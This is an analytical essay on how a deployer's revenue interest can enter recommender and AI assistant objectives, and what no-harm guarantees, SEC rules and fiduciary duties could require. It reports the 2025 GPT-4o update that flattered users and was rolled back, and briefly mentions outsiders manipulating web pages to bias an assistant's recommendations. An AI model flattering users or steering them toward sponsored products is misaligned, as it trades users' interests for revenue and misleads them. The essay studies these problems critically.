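# Keeping a deployer's revenue interest in a model's training objective from harming users

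## How a revenue term enters a model's objective

Recommender systems and AI assistants make choices for the people who use them. A recommender decides which videos, products or hotels a person sees, and in what order. An assistant is a language model that answers questions in conversation. It writes its answers, but they can also be recommendations, as when someone asks where to stay in Lisbon. The deployer is the company that runs the system and earns money from its use. Its income may come from a commission on each booking, from sellers who pay for a better position, or from subscribers who keep coming back.

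Engineers train or tune a model to increase a quantity called its objective. A deployer can add a revenue term to this objective, to reward the model for what the deployer earns. People disagree about whether a deployer can do this without harming users. Harm here means a loss of user value, which is how well an outcome serves the user's own considered interests. A user can click on something, or even buy it, and be worse off by that standard.

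### Scores and rankings

Large recommenders usually work in stages. In the hotel search system that *MERIT* (2025) describes, a traveller's query passes through matching, pre-ranking and ranking, and the traveller sees the highest-scoring hotels. The system logs clicks and orders and uses them to update its parameters, so bookings affect later rankings.

Lu, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking*, set out what goes into such a score at a large online marketplace. The marketplace gathers up to about 500 items related to the one on the visitor's screen. A model estimates the probability that this visitor will buy each of them. The system turns the estimate into a score and fills the slots on the page, as many as fifty, from the top down, all within about a tenth of a second. The score was:

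score = (purchase probability × commission rate × price) + w × (purchase probability × ad rate × price)

The commission rate runs from 3% to 15%, depending on the item's category and price. The ad rate is an extra share of the price that a seller chooses to pay for visibility. This makes the item a sponsored option, meaning one for which someone pays the deployer. The number w sets how much a dollar of advertising counts relative to a dollar of commission. Both halves of the formula measure money, and the formula accounts for the shopper only through the purchase probability, which Lu and colleagues use as their measure of relevance.

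A social feed's score can have the same structure with different terms. According to Mintlify's documentation of X's published feed code, the score multiplies the predicted probability of each action (such as sharing a post, lingering on it or following its author) by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. The sum has no revenue term, although X's own description of the 2026 release lists advertisements among the sources of candidates.

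Such a score concerns one item on one visit. Some recommenders look further ahead using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number as reward and learns to collect more reward over time. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) apply it at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*. At each swipe, the system takes in the user's history, chooses a video and observes the response, such as seconds watched. The system learns a policy, which is a rule, learned or written, for choosing what to show or say. It is trained to maximize the total reward over the session, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

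### Three hotel offers

A small example makes the conflict concrete. A traveller asks an assistant for a room, and the assistant can recommend one of three offers.

| Offer | User value (u) | Commission (r) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 |

The user values are assumed; booking sites don't observe them directly. All three offers are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other offer is better on one of the two counts without being worse on the other. The baseline is the policy the deployer would have run with no revenue term, which picks A.

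If the deployer scores each offer as u + λr, where λ is the weight on revenue, the scores at λ = 0.5 are 10.5, 9 and 8, and the traveller still gets A. At λ = 1 they are 11, 11 and 12, and the traveller gets C. Compared with A, the deployer gains 7 and the traveller loses 6, although no one wrote a rule against the traveller. U and R denote the user value and revenue of a whole policy, across all travellers and queries.

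### How an assistant learns from a reward

An assistant's policy depends on billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts, rather than on a rule for sorting a list. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour, much as w shapes the marketplace's page.

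People cannot rate every response during training, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to rate responses in their place. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes Meta's version for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators rank replies by how engaging they are. The reward model gives each reply a score s, and training fits these scores so that the probability that annotators rank the first of two replies above the second is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce replies with high scores.

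Revenue's influence is therefore easier to audit in a marketplace than in a model trained with reinforcement learning. A marketplace can change w overnight, and an auditor with access can look it up. After reinforcement learning, the model recommends C slightly more often than it otherwise would, but there is no single parameter for an auditor to look up.

### Where revenue gets in

The direct way to include revenue is to add a term for it to the score or reward, as the marketplace's formula does. The same method works for language models. In *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026), a model writes the text of an advertisement while a pricing rule sets the price. Revenue is the price if the item sells and zero if it doesn't. The objective is expected revenue minus a penalty that grows as the model's writing drifts away from a fixed reference model's. The penalty keeps the language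 from becoming strange but doesn't account for the buyer's gain. *RELATE* (2026), also about advertising text, includes the conversion rate (roughly, how many viewers go on to buy) in the reward along with creative quality and diversity.

The public record on revenue terms is thinner for assistants' answers than for advertisements, and readers mostly don't expect a sales pitch in an answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the platforms' official documentation as of May 2026. For the assistants that carried advertising, including ChatGPT, the documentation described it as separate from the answer. Qiu and Mei knew of no production system that disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text, although researchers have proposed many such auctions. So as far as outsiders can tell, an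 explicit revenue term for an assistant's own prose has been proposed but not deployed.

Revenue can also enter the objective through a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Cai and colleagues explain that at Kuaishou, long-term engagement drives the number of daily users, which in turn drives revenue. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, say that commercial entities will often aim to optimise retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days. Their employer, Chai Research, runs an app of companion chatbots. They labelled a reply as good if the user went on chatting after it, trained a reward model on those labels, and had the system draft several replies each time and send the one with the highest score. This method favours whatever keeps people on the app, even though the calculation includes no sum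 of money. Conversations grew by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%.

Proxies for revenue track even the deployer's own goals only loosely. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on the performance of real advertisements picked the better of two unseen ads about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers also had to add a length penalty because the ad-writing model had drifted towards longer text. One version of a Meta chat model beat its predecessor on a reward model's scores in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but depth of engagement among real users then fell by 2.9%.

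A revenue interest can also enter when the deployer chooses which version to release. Training yields many candidates, and deployers compare them in A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions. Meta typically gave each group 10% of traffic and measured for a week how regularly people engaged and, among those who engaged at all, how much. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch improved on the one before. Nie and colleagues also used the tests to choose a training method, switching from one reinforcement learning algorithm to another because the new one gave better engagement.

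This kind of selection can have the same effect as a revenue term even when the reward contains none. Suppose the hotel assistant's deployer trains two versions on user value alone. One always recommends A, while the other, by an accident of training, recommends C one time in ten. If every recommendation leads to a booking, the second version earns 1.7 per traveller instead of 1, while average user value falls from 10 to 9.4. An A/B test that measures only commission would show the 70% gain but not the 6% loss in user value.

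OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a very large-scale example of metrics influencing a release. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to an added training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says helped weaken the signal that had held flattery in check. These ratings are a proxy for user value, and neither OpenAI's account nor the press reporting describes a revenue term in the reward. The commercial pressure appears in the release decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees told them that users preferred this candidate's responses and were more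 likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone said that it felt off.

Finally, a deployer can instruct the model through the system prompt without changing its training. The system prompt is text that the deployer places ahead of the user's conversation, and it takes effect at run time. In the same episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery before the full rollback began the next day. One added line asking the assistant to favour high-commission hotels could move a traveller from A to C just as quickly, if the model complies. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) outlines a related design in which the system fetches sponsored text for each query, tags it and adds it to the model's input along with ordinary search results. Someone asking for running shoes under $100 would then read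 about a new brand that had paid to be included.

### What a change to the training objective can reach

An explicit revenue term is easy to deal with because whoever controls the objective can delete it, reduce its weight or limit it. They can do the same with a proxy for revenue, but only after someone has recognised it as a proxy. For example, removing commission from the hotel assistant's reward does little if the reward still includes a bonus for return visits and C's owners run a loyalty scheme. It also matters which model's objective is at issue. At Chai, the reward model chose among finished drafts and never changed the chatbot's parameters, so changing the chatbot's training would have left that selection mechanism in place.

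Release decisions and system prompts lie outside the training objective. A deployer can train every candidate model on user value alone and still release the one that earns the most. Training can at most change how a model responds to a commercial instruction in its system prompt, which is what tests of sponsored prompts examine. Run-time arrangements can also affect later training. Wu and Bao point out that developers train later models on users' reactions to earlier ones. If sponsored answers enter that data unlabeled, the next model can learn the sponsor's preference as if it were ordinary good advice. Wu and Bao base this warning on how training works and did not test it experimentally.

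### When the term does no harm

Suppose the commissions in the hotel example were reversed, with A paying 8 and C paying 1. The model would then pick A however large the weight on revenue, so the traveller would lose nothing from the revenue term.

Real commissions fall between the two cases. In the marketplace's historical data, Lu and colleagues found that commission income closely followed the number of purchases, so more relevant rankings brought in more of it. Advertising fees worked against relevance, and policies that raised total revenue usually increased advertising income and reduced commission income. Commissions still favor expensive items because they are a percentage of the price. If a visitor is equally likely to buy either of two items with the same commission rate, the more expensive one ranks higher.

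Return visits can also be read in two ways. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", and a traveller who got A probably would come back. But the people whom the April update flattered also came back. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) concludes that platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys, to find out what users value over the long term.

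Qiu and Mei measure the money's effect as commercial influence, which they define as the probability that the system recommends a product with the commercial intervention minus the probability without it. For offer C at λ = 1, this is 1 − 0, the maximum. With the commissions reversed, it is zero. There are also intermediate cases, such as when a commission breaks the tie between two rooms that suit the traveller equally well. The commission then influences the recommendation without harming the traveller, and Qiu and Mei accept that people with limited attention may even benefit when a system shows them a relevant product.

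A deployer can therefore offer different guarantees. A no-influence guarantee means that outputs would be the same whatever the deployer stood to earn. A no-harm guarantee means only that users do at least as well as under the baseline, so it allows the tie-break. A bounded-harm guarantee means that users lose at most a stated amount compared with the baseline. With a limit of 3, the hotel assistant could recommend B but not C.

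Proposals for handling the revenue term fall into four groups. The first combines revenue and user value in a single score, with a carefully chosen weight λ. The second maximises revenue while keeping user value at or above a minimum, often with a Lagrange multiplier μ, a penalty weight that training adjusts until the limit holds. The third is stricter: the deployer may earn any amount from the outcome, but the system's decisions must not depend on the amounts. The fourth and strictest keeps revenue out of the model altogether, including proxies for revenue and sponsored instructions, and leaves the deployer to earn money from subscriptions or from advertisements that are separate from the answer.

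## What a guarantee of no harm could mean

A deployer that promises its revenue term won't harm users could mean several things. The no-influence, no-harm and bounded-harm guarantees are promises about what the user receives, while a no-incentive guarantee is a promise that the objective doesn't reward revenue gained by leaving the user worse off than under the baseline.

### Which guarantees imply which

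| Guarantee | Condition | Offers permitted in the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | The recommendation would be the same at any commissions | A |
| No incentive | The objective gives no credit for commission on an offer worth less to the user than the baseline's choice | A, if the model maximises the objective exactly; otherwise any, by mistake |
| No harm | User value is at least the baseline's 10 | A |
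| Bounded harm, limit 3 | User value is at least 7 | A or B |

No influence is the strictest promise about what users receive. It requires the assistant's recommendation to stay the same under every possible set of commissions, including when all of them are zero. With zero commissions, the revenue term adds nothing to any offer's score, so the assistant recommends whatever the baseline would. It must therefore make the same recommendation under every other set of commissions, and the traveller loses nothing. So no influence implies no harm, and no harm implies bounded harm with any limit.

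The implications don't hold in reverse. A commission can influence the assistant without harming the user if it only breaks a tie, for example by moving the assistant from A to a fourth offer, D, that is also worth 10 but pays 3. Recommending B stays within a limit of 3 but breaks the no-harm guarantee.

A deployer can give a no-incentive guarantee by crediting commission only on offers worth at least as much to the user as the baseline's choice. At λ = 1, offers A, B and C would then score 11, 7 and 4, and C would stay at 4 however much its owners paid. A system that maximised this objective exactly, using correct user values, would never harm the traveller. Real training is less exact, so a model can still do harm that its objective doesn't reward. For example, the model that recommended C one time in ten had learned from user value alone.

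An assistant can also be harmless today while its objective still rewards harm. With a score of u + 0.5r, the traveller gets A and loses nothing. But C's commission of 8 adds 4 points to its score. If C's owners raised the commission to 14, C would score 11 and beat A's 10.5. A deployer that tested the assistant before the increase would have found no harm.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) formalises this point with diagrams in which arrows run from an agent's action, through facts about the world, to the quantity the agent maximises. The agent can have an incentive to control a fact only if a path runs from its action through that fact to that quantity. A commission set as a percentage of the price creates such a path, because the recommendation affects what the traveller spends and the spending affects the commission. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental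 Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes an incentive to control a variable from an incentive to respond to one. In these terms, a no-influence guarantee stops the assistant from responding to commission rates, while a no-incentive guarantee removes the reward for making the traveller worse off.

A deployer can't check a no-harm or bounded-harm guarantee without knowing the user values, which booking sites don't observe. To check a no-influence guarantee, it needs to know only whether the recommendation changes when the commissions do. But a deployer that noticed C pays well could write a rule that always recommends C. The rule would pass this test, because its recommendation would be the same at any commission, including zero, yet it would leave every traveller 6 worse off. The guarantee must therefore also require that the deployer would have chosen the same rule if C paid nothing.

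### Averages, groups, users and decisions

Suppose the assistant recommends A to half of all travellers and C to the other half. Half of the travellers lose 6, but the average loss is 3, so the deployer has kept a bounded-harm guarantee with a limit of 3 if the guarantee applies to the average.

Which guarantees hold then depends on who gets C. If C always goes to people who book on a phone, that group loses 6 per booking, and a guarantee for each group fails. If the assistant alternates between A and C for everyone, each regular user loses an average of 3 per booking. A guarantee for each group or each user then holds, and only a guarantee for each decision fails. When all the guarantees use the same limit per booking, a guarantee for each decision implies one for each user, which implies one for each group and for the average.

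How much a guarantee about the average traveller differs from a guarantee about each traveller depends on how good the baseline is. If the baseline already gives every traveller the best available offer, nobody can gain, so any loss lowers the average. Real baselines make mistakes, and a new policy can correct some of them. Those gains can offset the losses of other travellers it sends to C.

An ordinary A/B test won't reveal what share of users a change harms. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a test in which half of the users on the old version get a good outcome, and so do half of those on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have helped everyone who would have done badly under the old version and hurt everyone who would have done well. The data are the same in both cases because each user sees only one version. The share of users harmed could be anything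 from 0 to 50%, and a larger test wouldn't narrow that range.

Knowing more about the users can lower the limit on how many of them a new version could have harmed. Suppose the users are business travellers and families in equal numbers, and under both the old and new versions 90% of the business travellers and 10% of the families are satisfied. Kallus's formula caps the share harmed in each group at the share satisfied under the old version or the share dissatisfied under the new one, whichever is smaller. Here the cap is 10% for both groups. A deployer could then claim that it had harmed at most one user in ten, but not that it had harmed none.

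Even a single decision can involve an average, because its outcome is uncertain. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) considers a disease that kills half of those who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills 10% of patients who would have lived without treatment. The paper splits the change in expected utility into a benefit and a harm, and proposes giving the harm extra weight so that an equal benefit no longer cancels it. For the hotel assistant, a no-harm guarantee for each decision could therefore mean that the traveller is no worse off in expectation, or that the stay never turns out worse than the baseline's choice would have. No deployer could honestly promise the latter, because a stay at any hotel can go badly.

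### Influence beyond the named product

The hotel example treats a recommendation as a choice from a list. An assistant writes prose, and money can affect the prose in other ways. In symbols, Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence on a product x is

P(x | do(π)) − P(x | do(∅))

where π is a commercial intervention, ∅ is no intervention, and "do" indicates that someone sets the condition instead of merely observing it. Both probabilities are for the same user in the same context, so steering one person towards C doesn't cancel out steering another away from it. A no-influence guarantee requires the difference to be zero for every product. If a commission moves the assistant from A to B, the influence on C is zero, but the deployer has still broken the guarantee.

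Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers, according to what the intervention changes:

- **Product advertising** changes which product the assistant names. It recommends hotel C.
- **Content framing** changes the category or the story. The assistant dwells on the advantages of beach resorts, a category in which C is prominent, and may never mention C.
- **Behavioural redirection** changes what the user does next. The assistant searches one booking site and not another, and the traveller chooses from whatever that site lists.
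- **Preference shaping** changes what the user wants. Over months of conversations, the traveller comes to think of a spa as essential.

Detection gets harder from one tier to the next. An auditor can count how often an assistant names C, but the count would miss a paragraph about beach resorts that doesn't name C. An assistant could therefore pass a no-influence test based on product names even if a sponsor had paid for the framing.

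Preference shaping also complicates the no-harm guarantee, because it can change the standard for judging harm. Suppose the traveller valued C at 4 in January and, after months of steering, values it at 10 in June. The recommendation leaves the traveller no worse off by June's values, but worse off by 6 by January's. A guarantee based on the user's considered interests has to specify whether it counts interests that the deployer helped to create, because if it does, a deployer could meet the guarantee by persuasion alone.

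The definition also covers influence that earns the deployer nothing. Qiu and Mei include outsiders who manipulate web pages to get an assistant to favor their products, and cite an experiment in which this made a product 2.5 times as likely to be recommended. A deployer's guarantee about its own revenue term wouldn't protect users from such manipulation.

### Compared with what?

The no-harm and bounded-harm guarantees both depend on a baseline. So far the baseline has been the same assistant without the revenue term, but a deployer might propose others. Suppose a rival's assistant would have recommended B, and a traveller with no assistant would have found a room worth 3.

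| Baseline | Its user value | Change with A | Change with B | Change with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same assistant, no revenue term | 10 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Rival assistant | 7 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| No assistant | 3 | +7 | +4 | +1 |

With a limit of 3, the deployer may recommend C if the comparison is with the rival. Compared with having no assistant, even C counts as a benefit.

The usual defence of the no-assistant baseline is that a free assistant might not exist without revenue to pay for it, so the assistant without a revenue term would be an imaginary product. This is reasonable, but it justifies only as much revenue as the service needs. Suppose the assistant costs 3 per traveller to run, and the deployer gives everyone the same recommendation. A earns 1, which doesn't cover the cost, and B earns 4, which does. The need to fund the assistant then justifies the 3 that travellers lose when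 it recommends B instead of A, but not the further 3 they lose when it recommends C instead of B.

A rival's product is easier to observe than a hypothetical one, but the rival may also have a revenue term in its training objective. If every assistant recommends C, a deployer that also recommends C does no harm by this standard, so the whole market can get worse without anyone breaking a guarantee.

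The best baseline for this question is the same assistant without the revenue term, because the comparison isolates that term's effect. But Qiu and Mei point out that a neutral baseline is hard to define for a language model, because its answers vary from run to run and with small changes in the prompt. A model can also favour some products for reasons unrelated to money. And because the deployer builds the baseline, it can make a no-harm guarantee easier to keep by building a poor one. An ad-free paid tier, such as OpenAI's, gives users a comparison they can see for themselves, but it is fair only if both tiers run the same model.

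Work on the definition of harm suggests that no baseline is right for every purpose. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action or policy chosen to suit the question, such as a placebo when judging a medicine or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) builds a default level of utility into its causal model. In the hotel example, a deployer could set such a level at 6, which would permit A and B and exclude C regardless of what any other assistant recommended. Any disagreement would then be over whether 6 is the right level.

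### The SEC's attempt at a rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, tried to turn these distinctions into law. Gary Gensler, then its chair, warned in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that if a firm's software optimises for the firm's interest as well as the investor's, it can create conflicts and spread them across all of the firm's customers at once.

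The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required firms to test their software for conflicts. Software would have had a conflict if it gave any weight to any interest of the firm. The firm would then have had to determine whether the conflict placed its own interest ahead of investors' interests and, if so, "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" the conflict rather than just disclose it.

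The proposal's examples make its test for whether an adviser puts its interest "ahead" of the investor's look much like a no-harm guarantee. An adviser's financial model might include the fee the adviser stands to earn. That is a conflict, but the adviser would not have to address it if the investor did at least as well as if the model had ignored the fee. If the model dropped an investment with acceptable returns because the fee was too small, the adviser would have put itself first.

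A firm whose automated adviser favours the firm's own funds could eliminate the conflict by removing the data that identifies those funds, but not by replacing that data with a proxy. It could neutralize the conflict by keeping the data and offsetting it, for example by giving more weight to the investor's costs or to risk-adjusted returns. It could also have trained staff check the output before passing it on.

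In the hotel example, a deployer with λ = 1 could counterbalance the commission by doubling the weight on user value. The scores become 21, 18 and 16, and the traveller gets A again. But this is the u + 0.5r rule with every number doubled, so it fails in the same way when C's commission rises to 14. The proposal also described a stronger form of neutralizing, in which other factors always carry more weight, so the biased data can't affect the outcome. That comes close to a no-influence guarantee. "Neutralize" therefore covered two standards, and a firm that met the weaker one could fail the stronger one as soon as its fees changed.

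According to the ICI, an association of investment funds, the commissioners voted three to two along party lines to release the proposal for public comment. Peirce (2023), who voted against it, objected in *Through the Looking Glass* that the SEC had given up on disclosure and on the idea that informed investors can think for themselves. Peirce also asked how a firm could know that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. Uyeda (2023), who also voted against it, argued in *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest* that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a pocket calculator and that existing rules already dealt with conflicts. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and asset managers, also called the existing rules effective.

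Ceresney, Chandrasekhar and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton made a more basic criticism in *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts*. They noted that the proposal's definition of a conflict didn't require any actual conflict, and that the SEC didn't specify the point at which a firm's interest came "ahead". The broad definition is the smaller problem, because it only decided which software a firm had to examine. The lack of a threshold matters more, and would be just as serious in a rule for hotel assistants. Without a baseline and a permitted loss, a firm can't tell whether recommending B puts its interest ahead of the traveller's. The SEC did say that a firm that couldn't tell should treat the conflict as one to eliminate or neutralize.

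The rule was never tested in practice. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, under a new administration, along with thirteen other proposals, according to the law firm Proskauer. In the withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC did not assess the rule's merits. It said that it doesn't intend to issue final rules and would start any future attempt with a new proposal.

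### Conflicts that harm nobody

The SEC would have let a firm keep a conflict that left investors no worse off. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) takes a stricter view. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over the important interests of someone who relies on them and can't easily protect themselves. Lange argues that companies that control AI assistants can become fiduciaries too, because they design the assistant to present itself as acting for the user and invite the user to depend on it.

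On Lange's account, a conflict of interest breaches a fiduciary's duty of loyalty whether or not harm follows. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that interest. By the same reasoning, it is wrong for a hotel assistant to score offers by u + 0.5r, even while every traveller gets A.

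Lange applies this to the metrics developers use in training. Optimising for feedback that tracks how much users benefit creates no conflict. A satisfaction score is an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and relying on one is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty when the developer knows the proxy is failing but doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start.

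The remedies are to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or, if neither is possible, stop the activity. Lange's proposals for neutralising it apply to the company, whereas the SEC's counterweights apply to the score. They include separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users, and having outsiders review the training. Lange thinks correcting the assistant's behaviour isn't enough, because the company will still have the same interest when it makes its next decision. Applying remedies to the company also covers release decisions, which a guarantee about the training objective does not.

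The best argument for so strict a standard is that a ban on conflicted judgement can be applied without measuring the difference between A and C. A traveller who sees only the recommendation can't tell which it was, and often nobody else can measure the difference either. But the ban also forbids harmless arrangements, and perhaps revenue that would have kept a useful service free. Lange does allow developers to make a profit and consider commercial factors, as long as they don't trade users' interests for their own. It is hard to tell from these principles whether picking D over A for the extra commission would be a breach.

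Lange acknowledges that the legal scholars Khan and Pozen object to treating online platforms in general as fiduciaries. Their objections include the difficulty of enforcing such duties at scale and the risk that the label will displace stronger regulation. Lange's proposal is narrower and covers only assistants that people come to rely on over time. It would cover a general assistant that someone had used for months, but might not cover a single hotel search.

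A deeper disagreement concerns consent. Lange attributes to Easterbrook and Fischel the view that fiduciary duties are the contract terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. A traveller might well agree to a free assistant that sometimes recommends B, and on this view the deployer would then do no wrong by recommending it. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute, but holds that a company owes its users more than the terms they accepted.

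## The case for weighing revenue and user value together

A traveller who would accept a free assistant that sometimes recommends B is willing to trade some user value for revenue. The case for weighing them together is that the deployer should make this trade openly, by combining user value u and revenue r in one score, u + λr, and choosing the weight λ carefully.

Revenue pays for the service. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, cite OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT of more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers. That is roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users, and somebody has to pay for the other seventeen. Some commercial content also helps the people who see it. If a family asks for help with a trip to New York, an airline's advertisement next to the paragraph on transport disrupts little and may be useful.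 So far, though, few people seem to welcome advertisements in assistants' answers. In a small survey that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, two of 48 participants called them acceptable and 31 called them unacceptable.

There is also a mathematical argument, which I think even opponents of weighing have to grant.

Suppose a policy achieves the highest possible U + λR. No other policy can earn the same revenue and give users more value, because such a policy would score higher.

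A weighted sum also favours sponsored answers where the deployer gains the most revenue relative to what users lose. For example, a sponsored hotel might earn the deployer 5 more than the best hotel in each of two queries, but the first traveller would lose 1 by staying there and the second would lose 4. At λ = 0.5, the extra revenue adds 2.5 points, which outweighs only the first traveller's loss, so the assistant recommends the sponsored hotel only to that traveller. A rule that gave everyone the same share of sponsored answers would not account for the difference in their losses.

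Retailers do something similar in profit-aware recommendation, ranking items by the seller's margin as well as their relevance to the shopper. The marketplace's formula, which multiplies purchase probability by commission, protects shoppers only to the extent that unsuitable items don't sell. A separate term for user value lets the deployer reject an item that would sell well but disappoint the buyer. Revenue may already reflect some user value, because disappointed users leave, but measuring how much takes long field experiments.

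### The option a weighted sum never picks

Engineers call pursuing several goals at once multi-objective optimisation. Usually no option is best on every goal, so they look for the Pareto-optimal options, which together form the Pareto set. All three hotel offers are in this set, and λ determines which one has the highest weighted sum.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
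| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | A |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.2 | C |
| 1.2 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 | C |

A and C tie when 10 + λ = 4 + 8λ, which gives λ = 6/7, or about 0.86. A wins below that weight and C wins above it, so a deployer that raises λ from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the traveller's value from 10 to 4. B, the compromise, never wins, because it beats C only when λ is below 3/4 and beats A only when λ is above 1.

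The weighted sum doesn't select B because a mixture of A and C does better on average. If the assistant recommended A to four travellers in seven and C to the other three, the average commission would be 4, the same as B's, and the average user value would be about 7.4, compared with B's 7. A deployer that cares only about averages therefore has no reason to want B. But three of the seven travellers would get a hotel worth 4 to them, whereas with B everyone would get 7. Leaving out B therefore matters if the deployer has promised something about each decision rather than about the average.

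The weighted Chebyshev method can select B. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best available user value, 10, with the best commission, 8, although no hotel has both. It then measures how far each offer falls short of each figure, multiplies the revenue shortfall by a weight k, and picks the offer whose larger shortfall is smallest. A falls short by 0 on user value and 7 on revenue, B by 3 and 4, and C by 6 and 0. With k = 1, the larger shortfalls are 7, 4 and 6, so the traveller gets B. The method picks A when k is below 3/7, B when k is between 3/7 and 3/2, and C when k is above 3/2. As k rises, user value therefore falls from 10 to 7 and then to 4, instead of dropping directly from 10 to 4. Maximising revenue subject to a minimum user value of 7 would also select B.

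On a real booking site the jump is harder to see, because each query has its own offers and its own switching point. Suppose those points are spread evenly between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, and each traveller whose hotel changes loses 6 in user value. Raising λ by 0.1 within that range then changes the hotel for one traveller in ten, so the deployer sees average user value fall by only 0.6.

The Pareto set can change with the design of the product. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, placed an advertisement at one of four positions in or around each answer, and asked people to compare the versions. They converted the comparisons into scores, with 0.25 as the average. Without a label, an advertisement late in the answer scored 0.352 for overall preference and 0.199 for how likely people said they were to click. An unlabeled advertisement after the end of the answer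 scored 0.281 for preference and 0.325 for clicking. The two earlier positions each scored lower than another position on both measures, so the deployer had to choose between the late and end positions.

When advertisements carried a "Sponsored" label, placing them at the end ranked highest for both revenue and user value, so the two no longer conflicted. A deployer trying to choose the right λ for unlabelled advertisements could have solved the problem by labelling them, at least if people click as they said they would.

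### Auctions that charge for damage to an answer

Some proposed auctions make advertisers pay more when their advertisement would do more damage to the answer. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, do this with a reserve price, which is the lowest bid an auction accepts. For each part of an answer, their system can draw on the text of any advertiser or on ordinary text with no advertisement. It scores the relevance of each text to the query. An advertiser may compete only if

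bid ≥ f(q₀) / q

where q is the advertisement's relevance, q₀ is the relevance of the ordinary text, and f converts relevance into value. An advertisement that is half as relevant must therefore bid twice as much.

In one experiment, the user asked what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The ordinary text had a relevance of 0.80, and Han and Dai set f(q₀) to 2q₀^0.8, which comes to about 1.67. Their rule then gives these reserve prices for the first sentence:

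| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Lowest bid accepted | May compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| SunWing Airlines | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

In the version that fills one sentence at a time, the system randomly picks either one of the remaining advertisers or the ordinary text. Higher bids and greater relevance improve an advertiser's chances, and a penalty keeps the odds close to what relevance alone would give. Under the payment rule, advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them.

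Han and Dai compared their auctions with an earlier design that puts an ad in every sentence. The earlier design produced an answer about Hawaii whose second sentence promoted NovaSkin's skin care. Over 100 trials, the new sentence-by-sentence auction inserted an average of 2.15 ads in three sentences and earned 1.64 per ad, versus 1.13 for the earlier design. Its answers were also closer in meaning to ad-free answers than the earlier design's were.

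Revenue per advertisement, however, makes the new auctions look more profitable than they are, because they show fewer advertisements. In the version that sells the whole answer at once, two advertisements at 1.07 each brought in 2.14, while the earlier design's three at 0.88 brought in 2.64, so the deployer earned about a fifth less with the cleaner answer. In the sentence-by-sentence version that allows repeats, the totals were roughly equal.

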